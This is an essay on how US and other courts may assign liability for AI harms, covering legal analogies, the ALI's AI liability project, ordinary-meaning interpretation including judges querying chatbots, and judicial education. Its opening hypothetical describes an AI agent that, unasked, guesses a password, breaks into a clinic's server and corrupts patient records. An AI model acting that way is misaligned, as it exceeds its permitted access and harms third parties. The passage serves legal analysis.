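In court, though, a comparison also brings its own legal rules. Suppose a logistics company rents an AI agent from a developer to track down customers who owe it money. While looking for one customer's address, the agent guesses a password, enters a dental clinic's server and corrupts the patient records, which cost $200,000 to restore. Nobody told it to do this. The developer tested the agent with reasonable care and the company supervised it with reasonable care, so an ordinary negligence claim fails. The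 developer may want to compare the agent to a book, but the clinic isn't complaining about anything it read. That leaves four comparisons, one of which splits in two:

| The agent is like | Who might pay | What the clinic has to prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product, such as a car | The developer | The design was defective, for example because nothing stopped the agent from guessing passwords | Depends on whether a safer design was practical |
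| An employee | The logistics company | A person who did this would have committed a legal wrong, and did it as part of the job | Clinic probably wins |
| An animal: a dog | The logistics company, as its keeper | The company knew that this agent tended to break in | Clinic loses |
| An animal: straying cattle | The logistics company, as its keeper | The agent got in and did damage | Clinic wins in many states |
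| A hazardous activity, such as blasting | The developer or the company | The activity is uncommon and physically dangerous even with reasonable care | Clinic probably loses |

The clinic's loss is the same in every row. Under any of these rules, the clinic may also have to persuade the court that corrupted data counts as damaged property, and courts have ruled inconsistently on that question.

Small changes to the facts affect only some rows. If the agent had broken into another server a month earlier and the company had known about it, the clinic could win under the rule for dogs. If the developer had used the agent internally and never supplied it to anyone, the product comparison would probably fail, but the developer would be the employer and the keeper. The employee and cattle comparisons are therefore more useful for models that a developer uses only internally.

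The animal comparison also shows how little an analogy can settle. Once a judge accepts it, the lawyers start arguing about which animal the AI resembles. The choice should depend on the reason for each rule. Dog owners get some leniency because most dogs are harmless and people know roughly what to expect of them. Nobody has such experience with a model that came out last month. Cattle owners pay for the damage because cattle predictably wander and only the owner can fence them in. A company that gives an agent access to the internet is in a position much closer to the cattle owner's.

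International lawyers have had a similar argument over autonomous weapons. They have compared these systems to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and Maas notes that these comparisons have very different consequences under the laws of war.

### When an analogy misleads

Crootof and Ard's *Structuring Techlaw* (2021) offers a general method for dealing with legal uncertainty about new technology. Maas quotes their warning that an analogy can serve an immediate purpose while hiding important differences in a technology's construction, use and indirect effects. Those differences may not matter in the first case, but they matter later, when other courts have adopted the analogy and lawyers have stopped noticing that it is one.

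In the mid-2000s, US courts hearing complaints about search engines compared the engines to newspaper editors, which gave search companies strong free-speech protection. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor, argued in a 2018 essay for the Knight Institute that the problem was the analogies courts had chosen, not their use of analogy. That seems right, because a court has to start from something when no statute covers the case. A platform also resembles a shopping mall or a telephone company in some ways, and governments can impose duties on those that they could not impose on a newspaper.

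Copyright suits over image generators show how a comparison can be mistaken for a fact. Artists who sued the makers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney called the models sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of their training images. Critics replied that the models store no such copies and work more like an inspector who measures every artwork in a gallery. If the artists' description is accurate, they have a much stronger claim that the model itself is an infringing copy. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss has to accept the alleged facts, and may accept a good metaphor too because it looks like one of them. In October 2023 the judge in the Stable Diffusion case avoided this by telling the artists to explain what they meant by compressed copies.

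In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway asked why a chatbot was like a video game and got no adequate answer. A lawyer who wants an analogy to last should name the feature that justified the old rule and show that the AI system shares it. For advanced AI, another question is whether a more capable version would still share that feature.

According to Jotwell's review, Ryan Calo's book *Law and Technology* argues that intuition and improvised analogies are no longer enough for technology law, and proposes a four-step method instead. Scholars have time to use it, but a trial judge with hundreds of other cases usually doesn't, and will probably keep relying on whatever comparison the lawyers explain best.

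### How scholarship reaches judges

Lee Petherbridge and David Schwartz (2012) studied about six decades of Supreme Court decisions and found that roughly a third cited legal scholarship, with more citations when a case was important or difficult. That is more use than Chief Justice John Roberts suggested in 2011, when he joked that a typical law review article might discuss Kant's influence on the law of evidence in 18th-century Bulgaria. But a citation doesn't show that an article affected the outcome, just as borrowed wording doesn't show that a brief did.

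Product liability is the best example of an academic idea becoming law. In 1960 William Prosser, a torts scholar, published an article on the movement to hold sellers liable for defective products even when they had been careful. California's highest court adopted that rule in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963) and cited the article. Prosser was then in charge of drafting a new summary of tort law for the American Law Institute (ALI), a private organization of judges, lawyers and professors. In 1965 the ALI published the rule as section 402A of that summary, although few courts had yet accepted it. Most states adopted it over the next two decades.

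The ALI calls these summaries restatements. Each one organizes court decisions on a subject into numbered rules, with explanations and examples. A section of a restatement isn't binding until a state's highest court adopts it, but a judge facing an unfamiliar question can cite it without searching through fifty states' decisions.

Restatements can also preserve old assumptions. The ALI's 1998 restatement of product liability defines a product mainly as a tangible object, and extends the term to other things when people distribute and use them in a similar enough way to tangible objects. Both sides can quote that definition in a product liability suit over ChatGPT.

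### The ALI's project on AI

In October 2024, the governing council of the American Law Institute (ALI) approved a project on AI liability, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Its reporters, the scholars who write the drafts, are Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale. In The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Geistfeld explains that courts have decided too few AI cases for the project to restate the law, so it will produce "principles" instead. According to Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), Geistfeld says these will set out "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require."

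The difference in name matters because a restatement gets much of its authority from the decisions behind it. The AI principles will have few such decisions, so judges will have to find the reasoning convincing. But the drafters have more freedom than they would if dozens of appeals courts had already ruled.

The project covers only bodily injury and property damage. That would include most catastrophes that worry safety groups, but not the losses of a customer cheated by an AI sales agent. The dental clinic would be covered only if its corrupted records counted as property.

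The reporters' own articles give some idea of what they may propose. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence. Geistfeld has argued that making companies pay for every injury their AI causes would make insurance much more expensive, and has also argued for reviving an older form of strict liability for products that malfunction. If the final text reflects these views, the clinic's best argument would be that the agent malfunctioned. Someone who wants strict liability for all frontier AI would have to persuade the reporters or the members. The ALI has not adopted any of these positions, and its members can reject a draft.

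Several participants have ties to current litigation. They include Carolyn Kuhl, who presided over the Los Angeles social media trial, and two justices of the California appeals district that will hear appeals in the coordinated ChatGPT cases. Justin Nelson, who represented authors suing Anthropic, and Marc Rotenberg, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy supported California against xAI, also take part, as do people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

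Discussing draft rules with a judge over several years probably influences that judge's thinking more than filing a brief does. The ALI expects members to set aside their clients' interests, and the mix of people provides some balance. But a large company can pay an employee to attend for years, which a bereaved family can't do. Only members and participants can read the drafts, so outsiders can't check whose suggestions the reporters accept.

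The American Law Institute scheduled a meeting on one draft for 26 June 2026. Ballard Spahr reports that preliminary drafts are already influencing legal and academic discussion, and expects courts to face many of these questions well before the final volume appears. Groups that want to affect the text should therefore send their arguments to the reporters now.

Some critics and judges distrust the ALI. ATRA's *American Law Institute* complains that the organization used to be scholarly and now promotes new kinds of liability. ATRA campaigns against expansive liability, so its objection is predictable, but some judges share it. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 2015 that modern restatements were of "questionable value" because they had begun to describe what the law should be. In 2018 Ohio passed a statute declaring that the ALI's restatement on liability insurance was not the state's public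 policy. Currier (2026) noted that two senators had more recently questioned the ALI about mass resignations from its copyright project. A judge who sees the AI principles as advocacy for one side will have little reason to follow them.

In Britain, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is trying a faster route, a legal statement on liability for AI harms. It published a draft and took comments until 13 February 2026. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the draft starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality in English law and covers, among other things, whether anyone can be liable without fault. Such a statement doesn't bind courts either, but the taskforce published one on cryptocurrency in November 2019, and a High Court judge adopted its reasoning the next month.

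### Why judges ask what a word ordinarily means

Once a legislature has passed a law on AI, disputes turn to its wording. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that an airplane was not a "vehicle" under a federal law against transporting stolen vehicles. Justice Holmes reasoned that a criminal law should give fair warning in language that ordinary people understand. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) adds a political reason for asking what lay people think, which is that the public can't keep a check on a legal system it doesn't understand.

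The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns that courts may give terms such as "frontier AI" or "transformative AI" a different meaning from the one experts intend. Legislatures can reduce this risk by defining their terms. California's SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk partly by numbers: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But courts will still have to interpret the words in a definition, such as SB 53's requirement that a developer's conduct "materially contribute" to the harm.

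Exact numbers can also become outdated. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a high-performance computer by its speed, and officials had to raise the threshold six times in a decade. A vague word lasts longer, but judges have to decide more of what it covers.

Mouritsen points out in *Ordinary meaning in common law legal interpretation* that US courts have no shared understanding of what "ordinary" means. The linguist Stefan Gries, drawing on work by Thomas Lee and Mouritsen, describes a scale on which judges have used "ordinary meaning" to mean a possible sense of a word, a common one, the most frequent one or the only one. An airplane is possibly a vehicle, but it is not what most people picture when they hear the word. A judge can therefore reach either result in *McBoyle* without misdescribing how people use the word "vehicle".

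### Dictionaries, text collections and surveys

Judges have traditionally used dictionaries, which list a word's possible senses but seldom show which one readers would choose in a particular sentence.

Some judges and lawyers now search large collections of text, called corpora, to work out what a word means. They read a sample of the sentences in which the word appears and count how often it has each sense. The Corpus of Contemporary American English, one of the most widely used, contains more than a billion words from 1990 to 2019, according to the National Endowment for the Humanities. Its end date is a serious problem for AI law, because ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and changed how people use words such as "chatbot" and "prompt". Frequency can also mislead, since people write about cars far more often than canoes but might still call a canoe a vehicle.

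A survey can ask ordinary people directly how they understand a word. In 2020 Kevin Tobia, a law professor, published experiments in which 2,835 participants judged whether various objects were vehicles. Neither dictionaries nor corpus data reliably matched the ordinary judgments. People who relied on a dictionary definition tended to count more objects as vehicles, while people who relied on corpus data tended to count only typical examples, so a lawyer who knows this can pick the source that helps the client.

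Maas cites a paper by Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter on the ordinary meaning of "existential risk." The phrase is a good test because experts use it in an unusual way. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes a definition that covers the early extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and the permanent, drastic loss of its potential. On that definition, a permanent worldwide dictatorship could qualify even if it killed nobody, and human extinction might not if intelligent machines survived and flourished. Most people would probably find both results strange, and they also hear "existential" used about threats to a company or a football club. Even among specialists, the related idea of an existential catastrophe is not completely clear, according to Greaves (2023) in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

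Researchers can test such differences by giving people short scenarios and asking whether the term applies to each. For "existential risk", the scenarios could include a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, a permanent dictatorship, and human extinction that machines survive. The results would help legislators, who could define the term if the public understood it differently than they did. Congress defined it in a 2022 law on global catastrophic risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, so a court applying that law doesn't need a survey to decide whether a dictatorship counts.

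If a statute left "existential catastrophe" undefined, a survey might not settle its meaning. Suppose 60% of respondents considered the dictatorship an existential catastrophe. No rule sets the percentage that is enough, and the answer depends on where the judge stands on Gries's scale.

Ordinary people may not want their own understanding of a word to decide what a law means. In experiments reported in *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2023), lay people deferred to experts about legal and technical terms. Many readers of a law on "frontier models" would probably assume that the phrase has a technical meaning that engineers know. A survey for a brief on such a law should therefore ask people both what they think the words mean and whose definition they expect a court to use.

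This research matters only if judges care what the words mean. *Traditional and Computational Canons*, which draws on a study of lawyers and non-lawyers, concludes that judges mostly try to follow a text's meaning when they claim to, although imperfectly. Sceptics suspect that judges choose a result first and then look for a dictionary that supports it. If the paper is right, better evidence of how people use a word should sometimes change a decision.

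### Asking a language model

Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta, who also takes part in the ALI project, has tried the quicker method of asking chatbots what words mean. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the dispute was over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Newsom asked chatbots about the word and found their answers sensible. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked three models ten times each about the phrase "physically restrained". The case involved a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him. Both discussions appeared in concurring opinions, which are not binding.

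Language models are an attractive guide to the meaning of words because they learn from an enormous amount of ordinary writing, and a judge can consult one in minutes at almost no cost. In *Extraordinary Meaning*, Miller (2025) expects more judges to follow Newsom but thinks practical problems make widespread use undesirable for now.

Researchers have tested how well models reproduce human answers, and the results conflict. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams put Tobia's survey questions about vehicles to an early ChatGPT model. They ran each prompt 100 times, because a judge learns more from the spread of answers than from a single best answer. Some prompts produced answers that didn't match the survey, and Engel and McAdams used the survey results to find a better prompt. That is reasonable for research, but a judge interpreting a new word has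 no survey to show which prompt works, and a judge who had one would have little need for the model.

Kruse (2026), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, used GPT-4o to simulate all 2,835 of Tobia's participants, giving each simulated person realistic demographic traits. The distribution of answers did not differ significantly from the human one (p = 0.915). The result is promising, but failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that none exists. Tobia's results had also been public for years, so the model may have been trained on them. A fairer test would use a new survey kept private until the model had answered it.

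Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) were less favorable in *Prompting from the bench*. They compared models with people who had answered similar questions about legal texts and found at best a moderate correlation, which they considered too weak for such high-stakes decisions. Models have improved quickly, and later ones may do better. But even if a model matched the public perfectly, the judge would still have to decide how to phrase the question and what to do with the answer. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, therefore reject the idea that language models can make judging objective.

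A lawyer can also reword a question to a model until it gives the answer the client wants. If each of 20 versions has an independent 10% chance of producing that answer, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The lawyer can then quote that answer and leave out the rest. A judge could reduce this problem by having both sides agree on the model and the questions in advance.

Gries (2026), in *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation*, suggests avoiding chatbots. His method uses embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a body of text, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. Another researcher with the same texts and software can repeat the calculation. A chatbot query is harder to repeat because the company that runs the model can change or withdraw it before an appeal. The embedding method can also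 handle words that did not exist when the texts were collected.

That company may also be a party to the case. A judge deciding whether ChatGPT is a "product" should not ask ChatGPT, because OpenAI chose how to train it and has told courts that it is not. A competitor's model has much the same problem, because its developer would benefit from the same ruling. In such a case, surveying people is slower and more expensive than asking a model, but the other side can examine the questions, and neither party has trained the respondents.

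## Courses for judges and the reference pages they read

Judges may never come across an article or a survey, but a course presents ideas to them directly, and an online summary is often the first thing they see when they search for a case. Matthijs Maas lists both courses and summaries as ways to shape precedent for advanced AI. Researchers have measured the effects of both more convincingly than those of friend-of-the-court briefs.

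### Henry Manne's economics course

In 1976 the law professor Henry Manne started an economics course for federal judges. His Law and Economics Center ran it, first at the University of Miami and eventually at George Mason University in Virginia. For two weeks judges studied subjects such as supply and demand, property rights and basic statistics. Their teachers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. The center paid for a beachside hotel, and judges could bring their families.

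Much of the money came from corporations and pro-business foundations. Manne recalled using a pitch about antitrust law to ask eleven large companies for $10,000 each, and getting it from all of them within weeks.

The course taught judges to compare costs and benefits. In a negligence case, an economist would require a precaution if it costs less than the chance of the harm it prevents multiplied by the size of that harm. A $50,000 safety test that removes a 1% chance of a $10 million loss is worth requiring, because it prevents an expected loss of $100,000. The Intercept (2018) quoted a judge who said that Manne's teaching had led him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain.

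*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) studies how the course affected judges' decisions. The course trained almost half of all federal judges between 1976 and 1999, including many Democratic appointees. Ruth Bader Ginsburg thanked the organizers for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses".

The center let every federal judge apply to the course and admitted them in the order they applied. From 1977 until the late 1980s it had more applicants than places, so judges who applied late had to wait for another session. The year a judge attended therefore depended partly on luck, although judges chose whether to apply and were not assigned at random.

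Ash and colleagues relied on that timing. They left judges who never attended out of the main analysis because those judges' decisions already differed from those of attendees and were changing differently. They compared the change in each attending judge's decisions after the course with the change among colleagues on the same court who attended in other years.

Suppose Judge A took the course in 1980 and voted against federal agencies in 40% of cases before the course and 58% after. Over the same years, Judge B, who did not take it until 1986, went from 42% to 44%. The estimated effect is A's increase of 18 percentage points minus B's increase of 2, or 16 points. Courts generally assign cases to their judges at random, so A and B should have received similar cases.

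### Effects on opinions, votes and sentences

The study covered about 200,000 federal appeals decisions from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 onward. To measure economic language, the researchers scored each opinion by how close its vocabulary came to terms such as "externality", "transaction costs" and "deterrence".

| Outcome | Change after the course | Main weakness |
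|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals opinions | Up about 0.3 standard deviations, or about 0.5 before 1987 | Fades in the long run |
| Appeals votes against labor and environmental agencies | Up 16 to 17 percentage points | Votes may already have been moving this way |
| Conservative appeals votes in economic cases | Up 30 points within six years | Small sample |
| Conservative appeals votes in other cases | No clear change | Small sample |
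| Votes in antitrust appeals | No clear change | Only about 100 cases |
| Chance that a convicted defendant goes to prison | Up 6 points | Clear for only about two years |
| Length of sentences | Up about 20% | Sensitive to the statistical model |

The change in votes against agencies is very large for a two-week course. Its effect on case outcomes would be smaller, because three judges decide most appeals. If each judge voted independently and was equally likely to vote either way, raising one judge's chance of voting against the agency from 50% to 66% would raise the agency's chance of losing from 50% to 58%. Real judges persuade each other, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

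The changes mostly match what the course taught. Judges became more conservative in economic cases but not clearly in others. The share of defendants they sent to prison rose by 8 percentage points for crimes other than drug offenses, while the increase for drug offenses was about half that and not statistically significant. Friedman, who favored legalizing recreational drugs, used to open his lectures with the topic. A general shift to the right would not easily explain this pattern. The judges seem to have absorbed the concepts more than the mathematics, since their use of statistical terms did not rise and may have fallen.

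The companies that donated because of antitrust law may not have got the results they wanted, or at least none detectable in 100 cases.

Ash and colleagues' lowest estimate for economic cases was that the course raised conservative votes by 5 points. Before the course, judges voted conservatively in 46% of these cases, so it changed about 9% of the 54% of votes that were not already conservative. By the same measure, Fox News persuaded 11.6% of its potential converts to vote Republican. To estimate the effect on the federal courts as a whole, Ash and colleagues multiplied the 5 points by the share of appeals judges who had attended, about 40%. The result, 2 points, is a tenth of the 20-point rise in conservative votes between the 1970s and the early 2000s. This figure is rough because the 5-point estimate is imprecise.

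### Did the course cause the changes?

The votes against agencies are the most important result and also the most open to doubt, because judges were already starting to vote against agencies more often in the three years before they took the course. If judges who were losing faith in regulation were more likely to sign up for an economics course, the course would appear to have caused a change that had already begun. The earlier trend disappears in several other versions of the analysis, while the jump after the course remains. Ash and colleagues still say they can't fully rule this explanation out.

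The results also depend on how the researchers weight cases and which judges they compare. Their main analysis gives each year of a judge's work equal weight, however many cases it contains. When they give busier courts and years more weight, the effects on language and on agency votes no longer hold. The effect on language also disappears when they include judges who never attended the course, perhaps because those judges were learning economics elsewhere.

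Even if the course caused the changes, the lectures may not have been the only reason. The center kept mailing material to judges and inviting them to further events. The course may also have introduced them to conservative legal networks and to professors who recommended like-minded law clerks.

The course probably still had an effect, because several kinds of decision changed soon after judges attended, mostly in the areas it covered. The 16-point figure is much less certain.

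### Irish cases on Wikipedia

A randomized experiment avoids most of these problems. Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, had law students and faculty at Maynooth University write Wikipedia articles about 154 decisions of the Irish Supreme Court. They paired decisions that came from the same year and area of law and had similar citation histories. They put one randomly chosen article from each pair on Wikipedia and kept the other 77 offline.

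Ireland suited the study because Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish cases when the experiment began. Ireland is also a common-law country, like the United States. Ireland's High Court is the main trial court for serious cases, and the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court are above it.

| Court that cites the decision | Monthly citations per decision in the year before | Effect of a Wikipedia article | Change |
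|---|---|---|---|
| High Court | 0.193 | +0.129 | About two-thirds more |
| Court of Appeal and Supreme Court | About 0.33 | −0.008 | None detectable |
| All three courts | 0.52 | +0.122 | 23% more |

The two increases look very different but come from almost the same number of citations. The High Court accounted for the whole effect, which looks smaller when divided by the citations of all three courts. The High Court result is also much stronger statistically. If the articles had no effect, the chance of seeing such a large difference would be less than one in a thousand for the High Court and about one in thirteen for the three courts together.

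An article added about 1.5 High Court citations a year (0.129 a month × 12) to a typical decision's previous 2.3. Most of the articles had been online for only seven months when the study ended in December 2020. The 77 articles were online for a combined 658 months, so the experiment produced about 85 extra citations (658 × 0.129). That is a lot of influence for articles written by students, but it is a small number on which to base a general theory of judging.

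The pandemic and the courts' vacations reduced citations to all the decisions during the study, so much of the effect came from decisions without an article losing citations while those with one held roughly steady. The comparison is still valid because both groups went through the same months. But the decline also makes the percentage depend on the method, and a model designed for counting events put the effect in the High Court at roughly double.

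### What judges took from the articles

A judge might have used Wikipedia only to find a case and then read the original decision. To test this, Thompson and colleagues compared the wording of later judgments with their articles, both posted and unposted. Judgments resembled the article on a case they cited slightly more when that article had been posted. This difference remained after the researchers removed quotations from the original decisions, but was then statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. At least some of the students' own explanations probably ended up in judgments.

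It is harder to tell whether judges or lawyers were reading the articles. Citations that supported the judge's conclusion rose, while citations to cases the judge distinguished barely changed. If only lawyers had used the articles, both kinds would have risen, because lawyers on each side would have found cases there. This suggests that judges or their assistants were looking for support on Wikipedia while they wrote. But the difference between the two increases was only marginally significant, and the researchers could not get the lawyers' filings, which would have been the best evidence.

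About five in six of the extra citations were neutral, meaning that the judge mentioned the case to describe the law but did not rely on it to reach the result. The experiment did not test whether the articles changed who won. Even a neutral citation can matter, because frequently cited cases are easier for lawyers to find, but it is far from a changed ruling.

Thompson and colleagues suspect that the higher courts showed no effect because their judges were under less time pressure. The High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, while the appeals courts had one for every 26. Their explanation is plausible, but another is that higher courts receive cases that other judges and lawyers have already researched. If either explanation also holds in other countries, reference pages will have less influence on rulings that set precedent than on those that don't.

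### Why AI cases may be different

Manne's course taught judges a method for reaching an answer in almost any dispute. Most AI courses don't teach one. A judge who learns how a language model works can explain the facts better, but that knowledge doesn't determine whether a developer owes a duty to a stranger. A course on AI safety that taught a general way to weigh small chances of very large harms would be closer to Manne's and would attract the same objections.

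A course's effect also depends on how many judges it reaches. Manne reached almost half of the federal judiciary over more than two decades. There are about 860 federal trial and appeals judges. If a course changed how 20 of them voted by 16 points, the average across all of them would move by less than half a point. The course could still have a large effect if one of the 20 got an important case, but its organizers couldn't plan for that. Ash and colleagues also found little evidence that trained judges influenced other judges on the same court. Their findings concern federal judges, while state courts are hearing most of the coordinated ChatGPT cases.

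One reason AI courses may be more effective is that few judges today know much about how AI systems behave. Manne's course changed judges' language most in its early years, when economics was new to them.

The Wikipedia result depends even more on its setting. The Irish articles summarized binding decisions that had almost no other free summaries. The best-known American AI cases already have hundreds of news reports and law firm summaries, so another page would add little. A clear article on an obscure but useful precedent, such as a state court's ruling on the duty to control a dangerous product, could help more.

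Judges may also be replacing Wikipedia with AI tools. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) invited a random sample of 502 federal judges to take a survey. A majority of the 112 who answered used AI at least occasionally in their work. Judges who like the technology may have been more willing to answer. If none of the other 390 used it, the share among all 502 would be as low as one in nine. Language models learn partly from Wikipedia, so its articles may still reach judges indirectly, mixed with other material and without a link to the source.

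### AI courses and guides for judges

Judges can now choose from many AI courses but rarely have to take one. According to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026), the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports state judges, knew of no state that required its judges to take AI training. Each of the 94 federal districts sets its own policy on using AI. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' education agency, published an introduction to AI for judges in 2023.

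Most of the teaching is about how judges can use AI themselves. WashU Law, the law school of Washington University in St. Louis, says it trained judges of the District of Columbia's highest court to use AI for research, memos and drafting. A panel at the Fifth Circuit's *Artificial Intelligence and Judging* session in May 2026 covered invented citations, AI-generated evidence and confidentiality. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the National Center for State Courts has built a practice environment where judges can try AI tools before using them in court.

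These subjects can affect who pays when an AI system hurts someone. Nobody has measured these effects, but a judge who has used a chatbot every day for a year will probably be readier to see its output as a useful document, and a judge who has caught one inventing a case may take warnings about its reliability more seriously.

Companies that sell AI to lawyers and courts help provide some of the training. The National Center for State Courts' *AI literacy for courts* presents free lessons for judges and court staff that the center developed with the Thomson Reuters Institute. Thomson Reuters sells legal research software with AI features. WashU Law reports that Thomson Reuters and its competitor LexisNexis showed unreleased tools at a conference of Pennsylvania trial judges. The tools write the memos that prepare judges for hearings. Judges need to see such products before they buy or use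 them, but Thomson Reuters also has a direct interest in AI law, because in 2020 it sued a startup, Ross Intelligence, for copying its legal material to build a competing AI tool.

Fewer courses deal with the law that governs AI. Duquesne University's *AI and the Courts* lists a two-hour online class in September 2026 on how judges should review automated decisions by government agencies. U.S. Courts' *Report of Privately Funded Seminars* (2026) lists several sessions closer to the disputes now in court:

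- George Mason's courses in 2024 included "AI and The Law" and a talk on how to regulate AI.
- Catherine Sharkey, a torts scholar at New York University, taught "Products Liability in the Digital Age" at George Mason events in Las Vegas, Miami and San Juan.
- Duke's 2024 master's program for judges included a class on AI, neuroscience and the law. Carolyn Kuhl, who later presided over the Los Angeles social media trial, taught in the same program.

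Searching this register for "AI" can turn up courses that are not mainly about artificial intelligence. George Mason's "AI on the Economics of Information" is mainly about advertising, privacy and data security, and the "AI" in its title almost certainly stands for "Advanced Institute".

Manne's center still teaches judges. It scheduled its introductory economics course for October 2026, according to the Law & Economics Center's *Advanced Law & Economics Institute for Judges*. Daniel Chen, one of the three economists who studied its early courses, gave three talks at a 2024 event for judges in Chicago, including one on whether AI can help courts be fair.

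### Disclosure and ethics rules

Federal judges may accept free travel and hotels for a course if both the judge and the provider disclose it. Under the U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy*, a private organization that pays a judge's expenses above a threshold (now $525, according to U.S. Courts) must publish the program's topics, speakers and sources of support. A judge who attends must check that the provider has done this and file a report within 30 days after the course. The public can see the reports for three years.

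The policy exempts bar associations, associations of judges and the National Judicial College, a large private provider of courses. It usually doesn't cover free online classes, because they involve no travel or hotel costs. It also doesn't cover state judges, who follow their own states' rules.

The rule on donors matters most for AI companies. A provider has to name any company that gives money specifically for a judges' course or for educating judges in general, but it doesn't have to name donors to its general funds. The rules on friend-of-the-court briefs have the same gap.

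One entry in the register shows why this information is useful. In February 2025, while OpenAI was defending copyright suits by authors and newspapers, one of its lawyers spoke on a panel about AI competition and copyright at a George Mason antitrust conference. The register lists the conference's main purpose as educating judges. None of the five panelists worked for an author or publisher, and the only funder listed was the George Mason University Foundation. The event was a law review's annual conference, so judges may have been a small part of the audience, and the entry does not indicate that OpenAI paid for anything. Still, an author suing OpenAI would want to know whether the judge in the case had attended.

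Judges have duties beyond disclosure. The Committee on Codes of Conduct's *Advisory Opinion No. 116* tells federal judges to assess each invitation separately, considering who funds the sponsor and whether it lobbies, files friend-of-the-court briefs or pushes for particular legal results. An earlier opinion also tells them to consider whether the sponsor or a major funder is likely to appear before them, and whether funders helped design the curriculum. Favoring one point of view doesn't by itself rule out a course, but judges should not attend if they can't get enough information to resolve their doubts about it.

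These factors would make it hard for either side in AI litigation to teach judges directly. OpenAI, for example, is a defendant in dozens of cases, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has filed a brief in *xAI v. Bonta* on the kind of question its course would cover. A university with broad funding and teachers who disagree has a much better chance of getting judges to attend.

The opinion also covers law clerks, the young lawyers who do much of a judge's research. Before the committee issued it, the Heritage Foundation had planned training for clerks that required them to keep the materials secret and promise not to use them against the foundation's mission. It dropped both conditions after criticism in the press, according to the ABA Journal's *Can judges and law clerks participate in educational seminars?*

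A party who learns that the judge attended a course can ask for a different judge, but will rarely succeed. In *In re Aguinda* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York let a judge keep a pollution case against Texaco after he attended an environmental seminar whose sponsor had received money from Texaco. The contribution was small and indirect, and the seminar had not dealt with the issues in the case. But in *In re School Asbestos Litigation* (1992), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia removed a judge who had attended a conference, partly paid for by the plaintiffs, where their experts spoke about a central question in the case. Under these decisions, a judge could take a general class on how language models work and keep a case, but could be removed for attending a conference on whether chatbots cause suicide that the families' lawyers helped pay for.

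### Education or lobbying?

The federal judiciary's official position is that judges need to understand economics, science and new technology to decide cases well. The Federal Judicial Center will probably never have enough money to teach them everything they need, so the policy treats private courses as useful and opposes limits on what judges may learn. Some evidence supports this view. An earlier study by Michael Baye and Joshua Wright found that parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with economics training, which suggests that the training improved those decisions or at least made them more convincing.

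Critics see such courses as a way for rich donors to reach judges in private. In Tillman's *Off the Bench, and In the Air*, Doug Kendall of the Constitutional Accountability Center, a liberal legal group, said that some seminars "wine, dine and instruct judges" in areas of law that sponsors care about. In its *Letter on luxury judicial seminars* (2023), Fix the Court complained that 22 judges had attended a Georgetown University seminar on originalism, the theory that the Constitution keeps its original meaning. The seminar took place in Sarasota, Florida, nearly 1,000 miles from the campus. President Trump had appointed all but one of the judges. In reply, Mauskopf (2023), then secretary of the federal judiciary's policymaking body, thanked the group and forwarded its letter to two committees.

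Groups outside the conservative movement also fund such courses. In October 2025 the Environmental Law Institute funded a climate seminar for judges at Duke, where one of its staff members taught "Climate Litigation 101". An oil company defending a climate suit could object to the seminar for the same reasons a union might object to Manne's course.

The early Manne course suggests a balanced list of speakers is not enough to make a course balanced. Samuelson, who was well to the left of Friedman, often talked about personal investing, and Orley Ashenfelter talked about using the weather to predict wine prices. George Priest, who taught there regularly, wrote that Manne gave liberal economists topics where they could do little harm. Ash and colleagues note that nothing in the course was outside mainstream economics, yet it seems to have moved decisions in the direction its funders would have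 liked. They suggest it persuaded judges partly because the teachers were respected academics who would not distort their findings. Accurate teaching can therefore be effective lobbying when someone with an interest in the outcome chooses the topics.

The strongest objection to these courses is that they are unfair to the parties. The other side can read and answer a brief filed by OpenAI or a bereaved family, but when a professor tells 30 judges at a hotel that strict liability would kill innovation, or that AI developers are ignoring a risk of extinction, nobody whose case may depend on the point can reply. The register lists the title of the talk but not its content.

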